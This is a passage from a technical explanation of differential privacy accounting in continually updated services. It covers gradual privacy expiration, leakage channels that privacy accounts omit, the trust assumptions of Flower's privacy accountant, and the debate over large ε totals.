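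Andersson, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration*, point out that refreshing a budget can multiply the privacy loss by the number of refreshes if old data remain in use. They study a definition that states openly how much protection a record loses as it ages. Let D and D′ be two streams that differ in one record, which arrived at time j. For every later time t and every set S of output sequences up to t, the definition requires

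Pr[outputs up to t ∈ S | D] ≤ e^(ε·g(t−j)) · Pr[outputs up to t ∈ S | D′].

The function g, which never decreases, determines how fast protection fades. If g is always 1, the guarantee is ordinary pure differential privacy. If g(d) = d, the permitted loss grows in proportion to the record's age.

Suppose the sleep service publishes each day a running count of reported bad nights. The simplest method adds fresh noise of constant size to each count, which gives g(d) = d. A better method draws noise for the same doubling blocks as tree aggregation, but adds the noise of every block containing a given day to that day's count. We can cover the days since a record arrived with at most two blocks of each length. Shifting the noise in these blocks by one hides the record, so g(d) = 2 log₂(d + 1) + 2 is enough. The table uses ε = 0.1.

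| Age of the record | Permitted loss, fresh noise each day | Permitted loss, noise in blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 30 days | 3 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 36.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 365 | 2.6 |

The slower growth comes with lower accuracy. After a year, each count in the second method contains the noise of nine blocks, so its noise has three times the standard deviation of a single block's noise.

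Andersson and colleagues also show how to trade between the two. If g grows like the logarithm raised to a power greater than 3/2, the expected squared error of each count stays bounded however long the stream runs. Under ordinary pure differential privacy, the largest error must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the stream's length.

This promise makes sense for data that become less sensitive over time. Andersson and colleagues give the example of a website visit, which may matter more a minute later than a week later. A diagnosis that Ada enters in the sleep app may be just as sensitive ten years later, so a fading guarantee just gives her weaker protection.

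### Channels outside the account

A privacy account covers only the releases someone enters in it. Xu and colleagues are unusually open about what theirs omits: the tuning of training settings, the choice of the final model and the results of live tests.

Tuning can add more to the privacy loss than the small size of the runs suggests. Xu and colleagues found that a run with 500 phones per round and a noise level of 0.54 produced a model about as useful as one with 6,500 phones and a noise level of 7. They used small runs of 500 phones to choose settings such as the learning rate. For the same pattern of contributions, ρ is inversely proportional to the square of the noise level, so a tuning run at 0.54 would have a ρ 168 times as large as that of a final run at 7. Fewer people would take part in the tuning run, but each would be much less protected. Xu and colleagues also found that the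 best settings hardly varied between Gboard's models, so tuning seemed unnecessary for many of them.

Dashboards and test results can reveal records too. If the sleep service trains its model privately but also shows investors the exact number of users with insomnia each day, that number has no finite privacy bound. Choosing between two models by their exact scores on private records is also a release, even if nobody publishes the scores, because the choice depends on the records.

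The choice of which events to log can leak private information. Apple's software on the Mac saved noisy reports only for words the user had never typed before. Tang and colleagues note that someone with access to the computer could type an unusual word and check whether the database changed. If it didn't, the owner had probably typed that word before, and the noise in each report did nothing to hide this.

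A crash can cause an extra release. If training fails after publishing a noisy result and then repeats the round with new noise, an observer gets two noisy versions of the same data. Google's new system prevents this by recording the latest published result with the key service. For example, if it published a model after round 200 and crashed in round 206, it can restart from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier.

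Many assistants also keep memories or a searchable store of documents. Suppose the sleep service puts Ada's diary entries in a store that its model searches when answering questions. The bound on the model's weights doesn't cover these answers, because the service reads her raw entries each time. If only Ada can see the answers, they reveal nothing about her to others. But if the store is shared, or if the service later trains on its answers, her records can reach other users without added noise.

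Companies may also use the same person's data in several ways. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says that if users opt in to improving Siri, Apple stores the searches they make through Siri and uses them to improve it. A bound on the noisy analytics reports does not cover this second use. In the sleep service, one quick fix trained without noise on recent complaints would make the Rényi total infinite for the people who complained, even if the service had carefully accounted for every other update.

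Privacy accounting can also miss losses from data that an operator treats as public. Google first trains its Gboard models on public web pages and counts no privacy loss for this step. Cyffers (2025) argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that if private data also appear in the public training set, the accounting should include their use there.

### What accounting software takes on trust

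The accountant in Flower, a framework for federated learning, works from values the operator enters. According to Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.supercore.privacy_accounting* (2026), the operator first enters a target δ, the population size, the neighbour convention and the method of sampling clients (the participating devices or organisations). For each release, the operator then enters the noise level, the number of clients sampled and the population size. The software returns the cumulative ε and the number of releases. It can also check in advance whether a release would exceed a chosen limit, much as a privacy filter does.

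The software rejects some inconsistent settings, such as Poisson sampling without the add-or-remove convention. But these records can't show whether the service actually added the noise, limited each client's influence or sampled clients as described. The sampling entry alone can greatly change the result. Suppose a service has 100,000 clients, uses about 1,000 in each release, sets the noise level to 5 and makes 100 releases. At δ = 10⁻⁶, Mironov's conversion gives ε = 12.5 without any benefit from sampling, but less than 0.17 with Poisson sampling. An operator who selects Poisson sampling when the service actually uses whichever phones are charging would report an ε that is far too low.

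The privacy accountant assumes a stable population. In a growing service, the operator must decide whether to count everyone who has ever joined or only those available today. If the count is too high, the calculated sampling rate will be too low, and so will the reported ε.

The module defines only one kind of release, which is Gaussian noise added to a sample of clients. It has no entry for a posterior draw, an exact dashboard figure or an answer from a memory store. The software can save and reload its total, but the operator has to make it do so. Starting a new accountant for each model resets the count to zero even if the same clients contribute to every model.

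### The dispute over large totals

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, argue that composition defeats differential privacy in practice. Citing a review of ten years of deployments, they say operators often start with ε at or below 1 and end up with totals in the tens or even hundreds. They consider the guarantee meaningless at that level and say operators need to measure the actual risk of disclosure afterwards.

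These deployments support part of this argument. The six Spanish Gboard models together have an ε of about 18. Apple's early settings permitted a total ε of two digits on the first day and three digits within a week. However, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez describe composition only as adding ε values, which gives a larger total than Rényi accounting when each release has a small ε.

A broader check is difficult because many operators publish too little. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the blogger Ted, includes in its main list only projects that state their privacy parameters and privacy unit, and lists the others separately. OpenDP, which keeps a public registry of deployments, notes that few guidelines exist for choosing a reasonable privacy budget.

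Operators accept large values of ε partly because small ones make models much less accurate. Cyffers cites an image classifier that reaches 39.2% accuracy on the ImageNet test at ε = 8, compared with about 90% for the best models without differential privacy. Cyffers argues that the difficulty of choosing ε is no reason to abandon differential privacy, because estimating privacy risk is hard under any method. Methods without a composition rule report no large totals only because they don't calculate total privacy loss.

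Cyffers also argues that a large ε can be less alarming than it looks. Ada's randomised yes-or-no answer, which is true 75% of the time, has an ε of 1.10. If people instead report one of 3,790 emojis and still tell the truth 75% of the time, ε is 9.3. Yet an observer who initially thinks all the emojis equally likely is only 75% sure that a reported emoji is the true one.

The comparison depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose the observer has narrowed Ada's emoji down to two equally likely candidates. If the reported emoji is one of them, the odds that it is Ada's become 11,367 to 1, compared with 3 to 1 in the yes-or-no survey. A large ε may therefore be harmless against an observer who knows little but offer almost no protection against one who knows a lot.

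Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez favour an alternative to differential privacy, a form of k-anonymity that limits the chance of linking any record to a person to 1/k. This doesn't solve the problem for a system that keeps releasing models because, as they acknowledge, combining two k-anonymous releases about the same people can quickly leave a record unprotected. They also acknowledge that no other privacy model handles repeated releases better than differential privacy. Measuring the risk after release would give only a lower bound, as any audit does.
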